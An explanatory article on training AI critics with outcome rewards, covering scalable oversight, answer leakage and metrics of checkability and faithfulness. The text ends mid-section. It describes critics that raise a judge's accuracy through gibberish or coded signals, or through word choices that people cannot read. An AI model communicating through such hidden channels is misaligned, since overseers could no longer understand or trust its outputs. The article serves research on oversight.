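# Model-written critiques that raise accuracy but make no sense to people

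## What is a critique, and how can it be judged?

A critique is a text that points out what is wrong or right in a piece of work. Teachers write them on essays, and referees write them on scientific papers. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now write them too, usually about another model's output or their own. A typical setup has three roles. The actor does the task, such as answering a question, summarising a text or writing code. The critic reads the result and writes the critique. The judge, which may be a model or a person, reads both and gives a verdict such as "correct" or "incorrect". One model can fill several of these roles. Machine learning textbooks also use the word "critic" for an older kind of component that only estimates future reward and writes no text for a reader. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that this kind of critic "is not a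 second agent".

### Why people want help with grading

Developers train and test models partly by asking people to grade what the models produce, which works only while the graders can tell good work from bad. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) gives two examples of tasks where graders struggle: finding every bug in a codebase and finding every factual error in a long essay. If training rewards a model for high grades, the model may come to produce work that looks good but contains the errors graders tend to miss. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) describes the same threat for future systems slightly above human ability, whose outputs people may be unable to evaluate accurately. Researchers call the general problem scalable oversight.

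Critiques are one proposed remedy. They rely on the fact that confirming a bug someone else has pointed out is usually easier than finding it, so a person who could not grade a piece of work unaided may still be able to grade a critique of it. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, tried this at OpenAI on summaries that each covered one topic in a longer passage. In one example, the passage is a story about a king, and the summary places it in a medieval kingdom. The critique is that the answer should mention that the setting is a video game, and the revised summary then names the game, Minecraft. People who saw such critiques found about 50% more flaws than people who worked alone.

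The asymmetry does not hold everywhere. Saunders and colleagues give the example of how to solve climate change, where checking an objection may raise economic questions as hard as the original one. They also found that their models were better at detecting that a summary was flawed than at describing the flaw, so a critique may leave out flaws that the model can in some sense detect.

In that first study the critiques were for people, and the critics learned by imitating critiques that people had written. Saunders and colleagues remark that a critic trained this way is unlikely to write anything that no human grader would have written. Much later work has changed both conditions. In the experiments of Kenton and colleagues, the judge is a small language model. In *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (Kim, Khalifa and colleagues, 2026), the critic writes for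 an actor model, which revises its work in response. Generative reward models write a critique of one or more responses and then give a score or preference that developers use to train other models; those in *EnGRICH* (2026) critique two responses and then choose A or B. All these critiques have a machine reader, a model that takes the text as input and whose performance shows how good the text was, and a person may never look at them.

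### Learning from the outcome alone

Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error. The model makes many attempts at a task, a scoring rule gives each attempt a number called the reward, and the training procedure makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. An outcome reward depends only on whether the final answer, score or verdict is right. For a mathematics problem, a program can compare the last number with an answer key and give 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, regardless of what the model wrote before it. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes training that relied almost entirely on outcome rewards. DeepSeek's model R1-Zero made 16 attempts at each question and was rewarded only for correct final answers and correct layout. If 4 of the 16 answers are right, the average reward for correctness is 0.25, and training makes the four attempts above that average more likely and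 the twelve below it less likely. The method is now standard. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, lists reinforcement learning on checkable answers as one of the three main ways to refine a language model after its initial training.

Developers can reward a critic by giving it a point whenever a judge reaches the right verdict after reading its critique. The critique's wording then affects the reward only by influencing the judge's verdict.

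### Four critiques of one wrong answer

For example, suppose a shop takes 25% off a $40 shirt and then adds 10% tax. The discounted price is $30, the tax is $3, and the customer pays $33. An actor gets the discount right but calculates the tax on the full $40, which gives $4, and answers $34. Suppose also that four different critiques each lead the judge to mark this solution wrong.

| Critique | Judge's verdict | Effect on the actor's revision | What a person learns |
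|---|---|---|---|
| (a) "The tax applies to the discounted $30, not to the original $40." | Right | The actor corrects the tax and gets $33 | Where the mistake is and how to avoid it |
| (b) "The discount is wrong. A quarter of $40 is $8." | Right | An actor that follows it gets $32 plus $4, or $36 | Something false |
| (c) "33" | Right | The actor can copy the number | The answer, if the person trusts it, but no reason |
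| (d) "velm oq oq 7 tarn" | Right | No guidance | Nothing |

An outcome reward on the verdict gives all four critiques the same score. A reward on the revised answer scores (a) and (c) above the other two, but it cannot separate (a) from (c). *Critique-RL* (2025) separates these two functions of a critique into discriminability, which means assessing the response correctly, and helpfulness, which means giving feedback the actor can use, but neither term covers the last column.

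The revision column is also less reliable than it looks. Kim and colleagues point out that a capable actor may improve its work without following the critique, while a weak one may fail to act on a valid critique. For example, a strong actor given (b) might redo the whole sum and get $33. Scoring the critique by the revised answer would then credit a false statement about the discount.

Critique (b) can also mislead a careful reader. Someone who checks it will find that a quarter of $40 is $10, as in the solution, and may conclude that the solution is right, rejecting a correct verdict because the reason given for it is false.

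Critique (c) is a case of answer leakage, in which a text helps its reader by giving away the answer rather than explaining it. Critique (d) contains nothing about shirts or tax, but the judge has learned to associate that string with wrong solutions. The string works as a private signal as long as the critic produces it only when a solution is wrong.

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) describes a similar hypothetical case with a human reader. A system highlights the words that supposedly mattered to a model's decision, but it picks random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when the model is wrong. Users find highlighted content words more convincing, so they trust the model more when it is right and make better decisions, even though none of the highlights show how the model decided.

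### Five ways to judge the text

Several different qualities are in play here, and everyday words such as "clear" or "helpful" run them together.

*Downstream utility* is how much a text raises its reader's accuracy on a later task. If a judge sorts right solutions from wrong ones 70% of the time unaided and 85% of the time with critiques, the critiques have a downstream utility of 15 percentage points for that judge on those problems. Where no answer key exists, a preference can replace accuracy. *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (2025) has an actor model write several revisions after reading a critique, and a judge model compares each with the original response. A revision scores 1 if the judge prefers it, 0.5 for a tie and 0 otherwise, and these scores determine the critique's utility.

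*Legibility* is how well a person can read and follow a text. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) grade the legibility of chains of thought, the reasoning that models write before they answer, on a scale from 0 to 4. A text gets 0 if it is gibberish or in a language other than the user's, and 4 if it is easy to follow throughout, even if its reasoning is mistaken. Critique (d) has utility without legibility, and critique (a) would too if it were written in Finnish for an English reader. The remark "this answer is in dollars" is legible but has no utility.

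*Plausibility* is how convincing an explanation seems to a person, whether or not it is true. According to *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), researchers often measure it by asking people directly or by comparing the words a model highlighted with the words people chose. A well-phrased objection to a correct solution can be plausible and still lower the judge's accuracy, while (d) raises accuracy but does not convince people. Plausibility also differs from legibility. "A quarter of $40 is $39" is easy to read but nobody would believe it, and a page of dense algebra may persuade a reader who cannot follow it.

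*Checkability* is how reliably a less capable reader can tell correct work from incorrect work by reading it, even when someone is trying to deceive the reader. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) define it by two conditions in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. In the notation used here, v(x, z) is 1 when the reader accepts solution z to problem x and 0 when the reader rejects it.

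- Completeness: for every problem x, the helpful writer's solution is correct and v = 1.
- Soundness: for every problem x and every writer of the same kind, including one that sets out to deceive, if the solution is incorrect then v = 0.

Real readers, human or machine, meet these conditions only approximately. Under the definition, whether a solution is checkable depends on both the writer and the reader, so an accountant may be able to check a solution that a child can't.

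Kirchner and colleagues use "legibility" for text that is both clear and easy to check, but text can have one property without the other. A critique that appeals to the shop's private tax records is easy to read, but an outsider cannot verify it. A formal proof can be too long for any person to follow, yet a small program can verify it. Critique (c) shows utility without checkability, because "33" helps a judge that relies on the critic, but a reader who cannot do the sum cannot tell it from "36". A critique that is easy to verify adds no utility for a judge that had already found the mistake. Every successful deception is plausible to its victim, who cannot check it. A claim can also be checkable but seem implausible. Many people doubt that a 25% discount followed by a 25% surcharge leaves the shirt cheaper than before, until they multiply it out and get $37.50.

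In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) consider it critical that weaker systems can easily check the outputs of increasingly capable models. The legibility tax is the accuracy a model loses when developers train it to be checkable as well as correct.

*Faithfulness* is how accurately an explanation reports what produced the model's answer. It applies to critiques and to rationales, which are texts that a model offers as the reason for an answer or verdict. Suppose the critic wrote (a) only after matching the exercise to one in its training data with the answer 33, and the point about tax played no part in its verdict. The critique would still be useful, legible and plausible, and a reader could check it with one multiplication, but it would not be faithful. Suppose another critic rejects solutions because they are short, and reports exactly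 that. Its report is faithful, but shortness is not a plausible reason to reject a sum, and the report does not help a judge or give a reader any way to tell a correct short solution from an incorrect one. A full record of the numerical operations inside the critic would also be faithful, but no person could read it.

The difference matters to people who monitor a model's reasoning, so Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, treat readable language and faithfulness as separate conditions, either of which can fail while the other holds. Faithfulness is also the hardest of the five qualities to measure. Nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, so researchers rely on indirect tests, and the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that the conclusions can vary with the task and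 the model. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that asking people whether an explanation seems right does not help, because anyone able to answer would already understand the model and not need the explanation.

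## How are critics trained to raise accuracy?

Developers can reward a critic based on what the model that receives its critique does next. When that model is an actor that revises its work, training repeats five steps.

1. The actor gives a first answer y to a problem x.
2. The critic reads both and writes a critique c.
3. The actor reads the critique and writes a revision y′.
4. A checker gives the revision a score R(x, y′). The checker may be an answer key, a set of software tests or another model.
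5. The training procedure makes critiques that led to high scores more likely.

An actor may revise differently each time it reads the same critique, so the reward for a critique is an average over the possible revisions:

r(c) = E[R(x, y′)], with y′ drawn from actor(x, y, c)

E stands for the expected, or average, value. In the $40 shirt example, if the actor reaches $33 in six out of ten revisions after a critique, that critique has a value of 0.6. In practice, developers estimate the average from one or a few revisions.

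The formula contains no term for a human reader. It can even give the bare answer "33" a higher score than the remark about tax, for example if the actor copies the number nine times out of ten but acts correctly on the remark only eight times out of ten. The three methods described next also penalise the critic more the further its output drifts from that of the model it started as. This penalty indirectly discourages gibberish, because the starting model writes ordinary prose, but it does not depend on whether a critique is true or whether anyone could follow it.

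### Software tests as the checker

*Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applied this loop to programming, where R is 1 if the revised program passes every test and 0 otherwise. Its method, CTRL, trains a critic for a fixed actor. Both start as the same open model, Qwen2.5-Coder. The critic writes an analysis, suggestions and a judgement of "correct" or "incorrect". Its instructions forbid direct solutions, but the reward does not penalize them.

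The critic first learns by imitation. Xie and colleagues ran the actor's programs and gave a model hints about the results, such as the input, expected output and actual output of a failed test. The model used these hints to write critiques, and the critic then learned to produce the same critiques without the hints. This training made the critic better at judging which programs were right but hardly helped the actor. On CodeContests, a benchmark of competitive programming problems, the actor's first attempts solved 7.88%. Revising with the trained critic's feedback raised that to 8.36%, the same figure as with an untrained critic.

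Reinforcement learning follows, using group-relative policy optimisation, which makes above-average attempts more likely, as in DeepSeek's training of R1-Zero. The critic writes eight critiques of one program, the actor revises once after each, and each critique gets the value

A = (R − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If two of the eight revisions pass, their critiques get A = 1.73 and the other six get −0.58. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every A is zero, so the critic learns nothing from that program. Xie and colleagues had first tried using a second network to predict how good each critique is, but its predictions were too unstable to use.

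After this stage, one round of critique and revision solved 11.76% of the problems. An untrained critic reached the same figure only when it could see the test results, which the trained critic could not. Revision fixed 4.73% of the programs and broke 0.85%. Five rounds brought the total to 16.24%. Five rounds with the critic also raised the score of GPT-4o, a stronger OpenAI model that had played no part in the critic's training, from 20.61% to 25.45%. But on another benchmark, LiveCodeBench, GPT-4o did worse after one critique from the trained critic (33.39%) than after one from the untrained critic (35.36%).

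The sample critiques that Xie and colleagues print are in ordinary English, but they are not always true. In one example, the task is to count the substrings of a string of 0s and 1s that have at most k zeros or at most k ones. The actor's program counts each group correctly and adds the totals, so it counts any substring in both groups twice. The critique mentions the overlap but also includes the false claim that the program misses some substrings. It recommends checking all substrings with nested loops, which is slower but gives the right count. If the actor follows that advice and passes the tests, the reward applies to the whole critique, including the false claim. Xie and colleagues report no test of the critiques on people.

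### Preferences as the checker

Software tests can't check summaries or conversations, so *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* uses a judge's preferences instead, in a method called Refinement-oriented Critique Optimization (RCO). The critic writes four critiques of a response, and the actor writes five revisions from each. The judge compares each revision with the original twice, once in each order, because judges may favour whichever text comes first. The average of a critique's ten scores is its critique utility, an estimate of how likely the judge is to prefer a revision made with that critique. For example, if the judge prefers the revision seven times, declares one tie and prefers the original twice, the utility is 7.5/10, or 0.75.

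Training then moves the critic towards a target in which each critique's probability depends on its utility:

target probability of c ∝ p(c) × exp(utility of c / β)

Here p(c) is the probability that the starting critic would write c, and β controls how far training can move the critic from there. For example, if two critiques start out equally likely and β is 0.5, one with a utility of 0.9 ends up about 2.7 times as likely as one with a utility of 0.4.

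With Llama-3-8B as the critic, this training raised average utility from 75.8 to 84.3 on a scale of 100. Actors that revised their work without any critique scored 72.6, so most of the score reflects what actors can do on a second attempt. The untrained critic added about 3 points and the trained one about 12. On MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, the actors' first answers were right 17.1% of the time. Accuracy rose to 22.9% when they revised without a critique, 25.4% with the untrained critic and 32.3% with the trained one.

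In the RCO study, human evaluators compared critiques of 200 responses. They preferred the trained critic's in 48% of cases and the untrained critic's in 17%, with ties in the rest. This is evidence that the trained critic's critiques seem plausible to people, but the evaluators did not have to use the critiques to find errors. The evaluators also did not always prefer the revision that came from the critique they preferred.

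### Keeping right answers and fixing wrong ones

Accuracy after revision depends on two rates. If a is the share of first answers that are right, k the share of right answers that the actor keeps, and f the share of wrong answers that it fixes, then

new accuracy = a × k + (1 − a) × f

Xie and colleagues simulated critics with rates of this kind, starting with 10% of answers right. A strong critic, with k at 0.9 and f at 0.3, raises accuracy to 36% after one round and toward 75% over many. A weak critic, with k at 0.7 and f at 0.15, raises it to 20.5% after one round and never above about 33%.

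A critic can improve one of these rates while neglecting the other, and *Critique-RL* shows this happening in mathematics. Its first experiments compared three rewards, all computed from the actor's answers:

- 1 if the revision is right and 0 if it is wrong;
- the same score minus the score of the first answer;
- 1 for turning a wrong answer into a right one, 0.2 for keeping a right answer, and 0 whenever the revision is wrong.

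The second reward subtracts the same number from every critique of a given first answer, so it ranks those critiques in the same order as the first reward does. Both rewards produced conservative critics, which kept right answers right but fixed few wrong ones. The third produced aggressive critics, which fixed more wrong answers but also made more right ones wrong. Under all three rewards, the critic got better at recognising one kind of answer, right or wrong, and worse at recognising the other.

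When the reward depends on the actor's revision, a critic can earn it without being able to find a single error. The smaller actor in these experiments gets about 66% of grade-school problems right at its first attempt, so a critic that approved everything would earn an average reward of about 0.66 if the actor then left its answers alone.

The remedy in *Critique-RL* is to train judgement first. In stage I the actor's revision plays no part, and the critic earns 1 if its verdict on the first answer agrees with the answer key and 0 otherwise. In stage II the reward is

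R(x, y′) + β₁ × (1 if the verdict on the first answer is right, 0 if not)

and the drift penalty now holds the critic close to the stage I model. The critic therefore earns more for helping the actor, but loses something if it misjudges the first answer.

For the Qwen2.5-3B model, adding the critic raised accuracy on MATH from 36.9% to 48.6%, while a critic trained by CTRL's method raised it to 46.1%. The critic's verdicts were right 82.8% of the time, compared with 69.3% for CTRL's, so a 13.5-point advantage in verdicts came with only a 2.5-point advantage in revised answers. The larger Qwen2.5-7B model gained 12.7 points on MATH, 12.1 on grade-school problems and 2.4 on a multiple-choice algebra test. When the 7B critic advised a 72B actor, 89.2% of its verdicts on MATH problems were right, but the actor's accuracy rose only from 79.1% to 80.3%. These evaluations measure revised answers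 and verdicts, not whether a person could use the critiques.

### Would the actor have improved anyway?

Kim and colleagues tested how much of an improvement comes from the critique itself. They gave one actor, Qwen3-8B, different kinds of feedback on the same first drafts and measured the change in its WritingBench score. The first drafts averaged 72.33.

| Feedback to the actor | Gain in points |
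|---|---|
| No critique | +0.97 |
| A generic critique | +1.01 |
| A trained critic's critique of a different draft | +0.55 |
| A critique of this draft, from a critic rewarded only for the improvement | +2.11 |
| A critique of this draft, from a critic trained with TAIScore | +2.78 |

About a third of the largest gain therefore appears without any critique, and the rest depends on a critique that fits the draft. *No More Stale Feedback* (2026) reports a similar contrast for agents in simulated shopping and science tasks. In one comparison early in training, a second attempt gained 2.82 points with a critique and 0.32 without one.

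Kim and colleagues address the problem of credit with TAIScore. A judge model reads the task, draft, critique and revision together, then gives a score from 1 to 10 based on whether the critique names a real weakness, whether the actor follows it, and whether that aspect of the writing improves. This separates useful advice from coincidental improvement better than an outcome reward does, but the advantage is modest in practice. After further training on its own revisions, the actor scored 75.96 with the TAIScore critic and 75.63 with the outcome-only critic.

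They also found that critics adapt to the particular actor that reads their critiques. A critic trained with Qwen3-8B as its actor raised that model's score by 3.63 points. Critics trained the same way for two smaller actors raised Qwen3-8B's score by 2.75 and 2.29 points. Three students compared finished pieces of writing as part of the evaluation, but they did not rate the critiques.

### Rewarding the verdict

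In a second family of methods the critic gives a score or a preference after its critique, and the reward depends on that verdict. No actor has to revise anything. These methods grew out of ordinary reward models, which read a response and output only a number. Developers train such a model on pairs of responses for which people have marked the better one, using the formula

P(response 1 is better) = σ(score of response 1 − score of response 2)

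where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The model learns to give the preferred response the higher score, but it offers no reason for the score.

In 2024 *Critique-out-Loud Reward Models* introduced models that write a critique of a response and then use it to predict the response's score. On RewardBench, a test of how often a reward model picks the preferred response, this raised accuracy by 4.65 percentage points for an 8B model and 5.84 for a 70B model. These models learned to write critiques from a stronger model, so developers who already have the strongest model can't train it this way. *Self-Generated Critiques Boost Reward Modeling for Language Models* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) removed that requirement with a method called Critic-RM. A model writes several critiques of each response, each with a score, and the developers keep those whose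 scores agree with people's preferences between the responses. After further selection and editing, they train the model mainly to write such critiques at first, then increasingly to predict the final score. Accuracy rose by 3.7% to 7.3% over ordinary reward models and model judges. People supplied the preferences, but neither method needed anyone to read the critiques to achieve its benchmark gains.

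Current generative reward models are trained with reinforcement learning directly on their verdicts, earning a reward when their choice between two responses matches the recorded preference. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) call this the mainstream approach in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) extends it to two models, one that writes a list of criteria for the task and one that applies them. Both learn from whether the final choice is correct.

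A model that guesses between two responses earns this reward half the time, and Wang and colleagues warn that such spurious successes add noise to training. Some developers therefore score more than the verdict. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the technical report on a released language model, describes a second verifier that cuts the reward when flawed logic leads to the right preference. Wang and colleagues reward critiques for resembling ones that people wrote. *EnGRICH* also uses human critiques. In its evaluation, GPT-5.5 turns people's feedback into a checklist and counts how many of a new critique's claims match it.

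Training on verdicts can also help the model that writes the critique. *Critique-Coder* (2025) trains one model both to write programs and to judge whether given programs are correct. The trained model scored 59.0 on LiveCodeBench, 4.8 points above the starting model and 2.4 above the same model trained only to write programs. Training only on judgements did worse than training only on writing programs. The score measures how many programs work, so the gain doesn't depend on the critiques being read.

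### Weak critics and stronger actors

Jin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, asked how much a critic needs to know. Their critic only has to give a general direction that does not mislead, such as that a condition is missing or a boundary case needs checking. It does not have to solve the problem or locate the error, and the stronger actor supplies the knowledge. They tried this on 60 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. The critic, Qwen3-1.7B, solved 40% by itself, and the actor, Qwen3-8B, solved 71.67%. With the critic's help, the actor reached 75%, or 45 problems instead of 43. With a different pair of models, the gain was larger on IFEval, a test of following instructions, where accuracy rose from 61.61% to 72.11%.

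Some of that gain probably comes from giving the actor a second attempt. Jin and colleagues did not test how well the actor revises without a critique, but they did test critiques chosen, where possible, because they had turned a right answer into a wrong one. Even with these, accuracy on IFEval was 68.29%, well above that of the first answers. Accuracy was 73.81% with critiques chosen because they had fixed a wrong answer, so the content of the critiques mattered, but less than the overall gain suggests.

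Jin and colleagues then used the critiques to train the actor. They kept a critique only if the revised answer was right and a separate check found the critique relevant and useful, because checking the answer alone could let vague or irrelevant critiques through. The actor learned to predict, without seeing the critique, what it would have written after seeing it. Its average accuracy on IFEval rose from 61.60% to a peak of 68.74%. On difficult science questions, it rose from 38.22% to a peak of 42.67%, then fell to 39.26% by the end of training. The critic received no outcome reward. Jin and colleagues compare its feedback to that of users who do not know the full solution, but they do not report testing the critiques on people.

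An actor that revises readily may also abandon right answers. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *ReCrit*, found that critical feedback led Qwen3-max, a large model, to change 6.98% of its right answers to biology questions into wrong ones. They trained smaller actors with a reward of 1 for correcting a wrong answer and 0.6 for keeping a right one, and a penalty of 1 for abandoning a right answer and 0.1 for staying wrong. For a 4B model, average accuracy after feedback rose from 38.15% to 51.49% across three science benchmarks, whereas rewarding only the final answer brought little improvement. The feedback consisted of templated objections to the answer, statements of support for it or requests to check it. The templates contained no information about the problem, so the actor had to correct its answers from its own knowledge.

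## How can a text help a model but tell a person nothing?

How much information a text holds depends on who reads it. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the example of encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. In classical information theory, the messages hold as much information about the opponent's plans as the plain text would, because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt them. An analyst without that power learns nothing from them. A person reading the critique "velm oq oq 7 tarn" is in the same position.

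### Information for a particular reader

Xu and colleagues define a measure called V-information, in which V is the set of prediction methods available to the reader. The reader tries to predict something, Y, such as whether a solution is right, with or without a text, X. If the reader gave probability p to the outcome that turns out to be true, the penalty is −log₂ p, known as the log loss. It is 1 bit when p is 0.5, 0.07 bits when p is 0.95 and 4.32 bits when p is 0.05, so confident mistakes are expensive. The V-information is the drop in the average penalty once the reader has the text:

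I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

H_V(Y) is the lowest average log loss that the methods in V can achieve without the text, and H_V(Y | X) is the lowest they can achieve with it.

Suppose half of all solutions are right. Without a critique, a judge can be right at most 50% of the time, with an average loss of 1 bit per verdict. If the critic adds a coded string, a judge that has learned the code becomes 95% confident and is right 95% of the time. Its average loss falls to 0.95 × 0.07 + 0.05 × 4.32, or about 0.29 bits, so it gains about 0.71 bits from the string. A person who reads the same string stays at 50% and gains 0 bits.

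With a codebook, the person gains 0.71 bits too. Classical information theory can't account for this gain, because processing a text can never increase the information in it. V-information can increase, because decoding lets the reader use information they couldn't use before.

The person's score of zero also assumes that they have had no practice with the code. The formula assumes that a reader uses the best method in V, and a person who studied hundreds of coded strings next to the correct verdicts might work out the code. Researchers usually estimate V-information by training one model with the text and another without it, which gives the model that sees the text a great deal of practice. A fair statement about people has to specify how much practice they get, and for critiques the natural choice is no practice.

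The choice of Y also matters. For the same reader, the bare critique "33" from the shirt example is informative about the answer but not about where the actor went wrong.

### Giving away the answer

Researchers studied answer leakage in rationales well before they trained critics by reinforcement learning. In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) had one model answer questions and explain its answers, while a second model, the simulator, tried to predict those answers. An explanation that contains the answer makes this prediction trivial, so the simulator made three predictions for each question: one from the question, one from the explanation and one from both. An explanation counted as leaking if the simulator could predict the answer from it alone.

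The leakage-adjusted score, LAS, is the average of two gains in accuracy, one for leaking explanations and one for the rest:

LAS = ½ × (gain among leaking explanations + gain among non-leaking explanations)

Suppose 80 of 100 explanations leak and raise the simulator's accuracy by 35 points, while the other 20 lower it by 5. The overall gain is 27 points, but the LAS is 15 because it gives the two groups equal weight.

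This adjustment can reverse a ranking. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday multiple-choice questions, the simulator predicted the answer 92.31% of the time with one model's explanations and 90.11% of the time with explanations written by people. But the model's explanations had an LAS of −1.31, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, while the human explanations scored 14.73.

Human explanations leak too. Hase and colleagues estimated that about 85% of the human explanations for CommonsenseQA leaked, though they do not think leaking makes an explanation bad. Human ratings do not remove the problem. Crowd workers rated leaking explanations slightly higher, and leakage was a better predictor of their ratings than the accuracy of the simulator when given both the question and the explanation.

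A rationale can also leak the answer and still teach a person something. In *Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales*, Sun, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022) compared ECQA and CoS-E, two collections of human-written rationales for CommonsenseQA. Annotators judged whether each rationale supplied background knowledge that would help someone answer the question. In a sample of 120 questions, 85.8% of ECQA rationales did, compared with 30.0% of CoS-E rationales. The paper gives different summary figures elsewhere (93% against 12%, and 88% against 7%), but ECQA is far ahead in all of them. ECQA rationales also leaked the answer more often. People who saw only the rationale could pick the right answer for 78% of ECQA questions and 43% of CoS-E questions.

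Sun and colleagues then sorted 1,221 CoS-E rationales by hand. About 45% leaked the answer without giving any background knowledge. For example, one explained why a discount store sells cheap books with "discount shop retail shop". Another 44% neither leaked the answer nor gave background knowledge, such as "This word is most relevant". Only 11.55% contained background knowledge, with or without a leak.

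Later metrics are meant to measure only what a rationale adds. *REV* (Chen, Brahman and colleagues, 2022) compares each rationale with a vacuous one that merges the question and the answer into a sentence, such as "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator." One evaluation model is given only the vacuous sentence, and another is given the rationale as well. The REV score is how much lower the second model's log loss is. On ECQA, two older metrics, including LAS, gave vacuous rationales high scores, while REV gave them low ones.

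Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *RORA*, found that plain leaks could still fool REV. Their method works in three steps.

1. A small model, too weak to do much reasoning, tries to guess the answer from the rationale alone. The words it relies on are probably leaks.
2. Another model rewrites those words to suit each possible answer, so that "The answer is True" also appears as "The answer is False".
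3. The evaluation model trains on all the versions, with a penalty for relying on whatever changes between them.

They tested several metrics on yes/no questions that take more than one step to answer, such as whether Chuck Norris could ride a horse. RQ, one of the older metrics, is the gain in accuracy from adding the rationale. The metrics use different scales, so scores can be compared only within a column.

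| Rationale | RQ | REV | RORA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant facts collected by people | 0.138 | −0.038 | 0.115 |
| The same facts plus the answer | 0.406 | 0.145 | 0.119 |
| Question and answer merged into a sentence | 0.376 | −0.005 | 0.043 |
| The answer alone | 0.406 | 0.147 | 0.038 |

The answer alone gets almost three times the RQ score of the facts, and adding the facts to the answer does not raise it. The facts get a higher RORA score than the answer alone, and adding the answer to the facts barely changes that score.

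None of these scores measures whether a rationale is true. Chen and colleagues found that two large models' explanations for their answers got similar REV scores whether the answers were right or wrong. A false statement, such as "A quarter of $40 is $8", can therefore score well if it is new and relevant.

Recent experiments on feedback mostly try to prevent leaks or test for them directly. *Feedback Friction* (2025) masks the final answer in the feedback but allows detailed solution steps. The mask would remove "33" but not "add the $3 tax to the $30 price", which leaves the actor only a trivial sum. The main experiments in *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?* (Cupiał, Pobłocki and colleagues, 2026) withhold the solution from the model that gives feedback, because smaller models tend to reveal it.

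*Test-Time Hinting for Black-Box Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a stricter check on hints for multiple-choice questions about images. The model that proposes the hints sees the right answer, so the hints could leak it. The check is to train a separate model to pick the answer from the four options and the hint, without the image or the question. With the hint, that model's accuracy was never significantly better than with the options alone, or than the 25% expected from guessing. Critiques could be checked the same way, by training a model to predict the right answer from the critique without the problem and seeing whether it beats chance.

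### Choosing what to show

A text can also carry a message through the choice of what it includes, even if each part is genuine. The clearest example is the extractive rationale, a selection of words from the input that supposedly explains a classification. *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* (Brinner and Zarrieß, 2025) describes a design that Lei and colleagues introduced in 2016. One network selects words from a text, such as a film review, and a second network classifies the review from those words alone. The two train together, and the first learns to select whatever words help the second most.

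The selector is meant to pick phrases such as "marvellous chemistry". But because it processes the whole review, it can work out the verdict itself and simply signal it to the classifier. The two networks could learn to use "the" for favourable reviews and "a" for unfavourable ones. The classifier would be accurate, but a person who asked for the reason would see only "the" or "a".

Even a short selection of words from a review could encode a verdict by which words it includes. There are about 75 million ways to choose five words from a 100-word review, so the choice can in principle carry 26 bits, and a yes/no verdict needs only one.

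Brinner and Zarrieß also describe a remedy from 2019 that adds a third network, trained to classify the review from the words left over. The selector is trained to make this third network fail. If the selector passes on only "the", all the praise stays in the leftover words and the third network succeeds, so the selector has to select the real evidence.

The text that people select can carry an accidental signal of this kind. Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, examined Wikipedia comments in which annotators had highlighted personal attacks. The highlights covered about 35% of the words in comments with an attack and less than 5% in the others. A reader could often guess the label from the amount of highlighting alone.

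Such signals also distort sufficiency, the standard score for a selection, which measures how close a model's prediction from the selected words comes to its prediction from the whole text. The comment "makes sense . have a good one ." had no highlights, yet this empty selection scored 0.971 out of 1 because the model had learned to predict "no attack" when given no words. Carton and colleagues corrected for this by comparing each selection with an empty one, and found that the highlights in harmless comments were barely more informative than no highlights.

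If a selector and a classifier share a private code, the selections should stop working when a new classifier, trained on whole texts, reads them instead. The new classifier must not be trained on the selections first, or it could learn the code too. Failure suggests a code but doesn't prove one, because selections without a code can also fail. In five of the six datasets that Carton and colleagues studied, human highlights were less sufficient for RoBERTa, the most accurate model, than for much simpler models. In *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025) tested four older and newer language models on human highlights. They found that sufficiency mainly reflected how the rest of the text affected the model, and that highly sufficient highlights were unlikely to help a model classify correctly.

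Critics have the same freedom as selectors, because there is usually more to say about a piece of work than fits in a critique. A critic could learn to mention layout when a solution is wrong and notation when it is right. Every remark would be readable and true, but none would be relevant to whether the solution is right. Paraphrasing the critiques would not expose this code, because rewording a remark doesn't change its topic. A judge that had never trained with the critic would probably gain nothing from them.

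### Extra computation

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It performs a round of calculation for each token and can use the results when it processes later ones. Any text before an answer therefore gives the model more calculation to use, whether or not the words make sense.

In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) tested how much the meaning of such text matters. They trained small models from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. The search algorithm A* first solved each maze and produced a trace, a log of every cell it considered and the estimated length of a path through that cell. Because A* follows strict rules, a program can check whether a trace is valid, which it can't do for reasoning in ordinary prose.

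Some models learned from 500,000 mazes, each paired with only its correct path. Others also learned to write the trace before the path. For a third group, Valmeekam and colleagues shuffled the traces, so each maze came with the log of a search through a different maze. The table gives the percentage of test mazes each kind of model solved.

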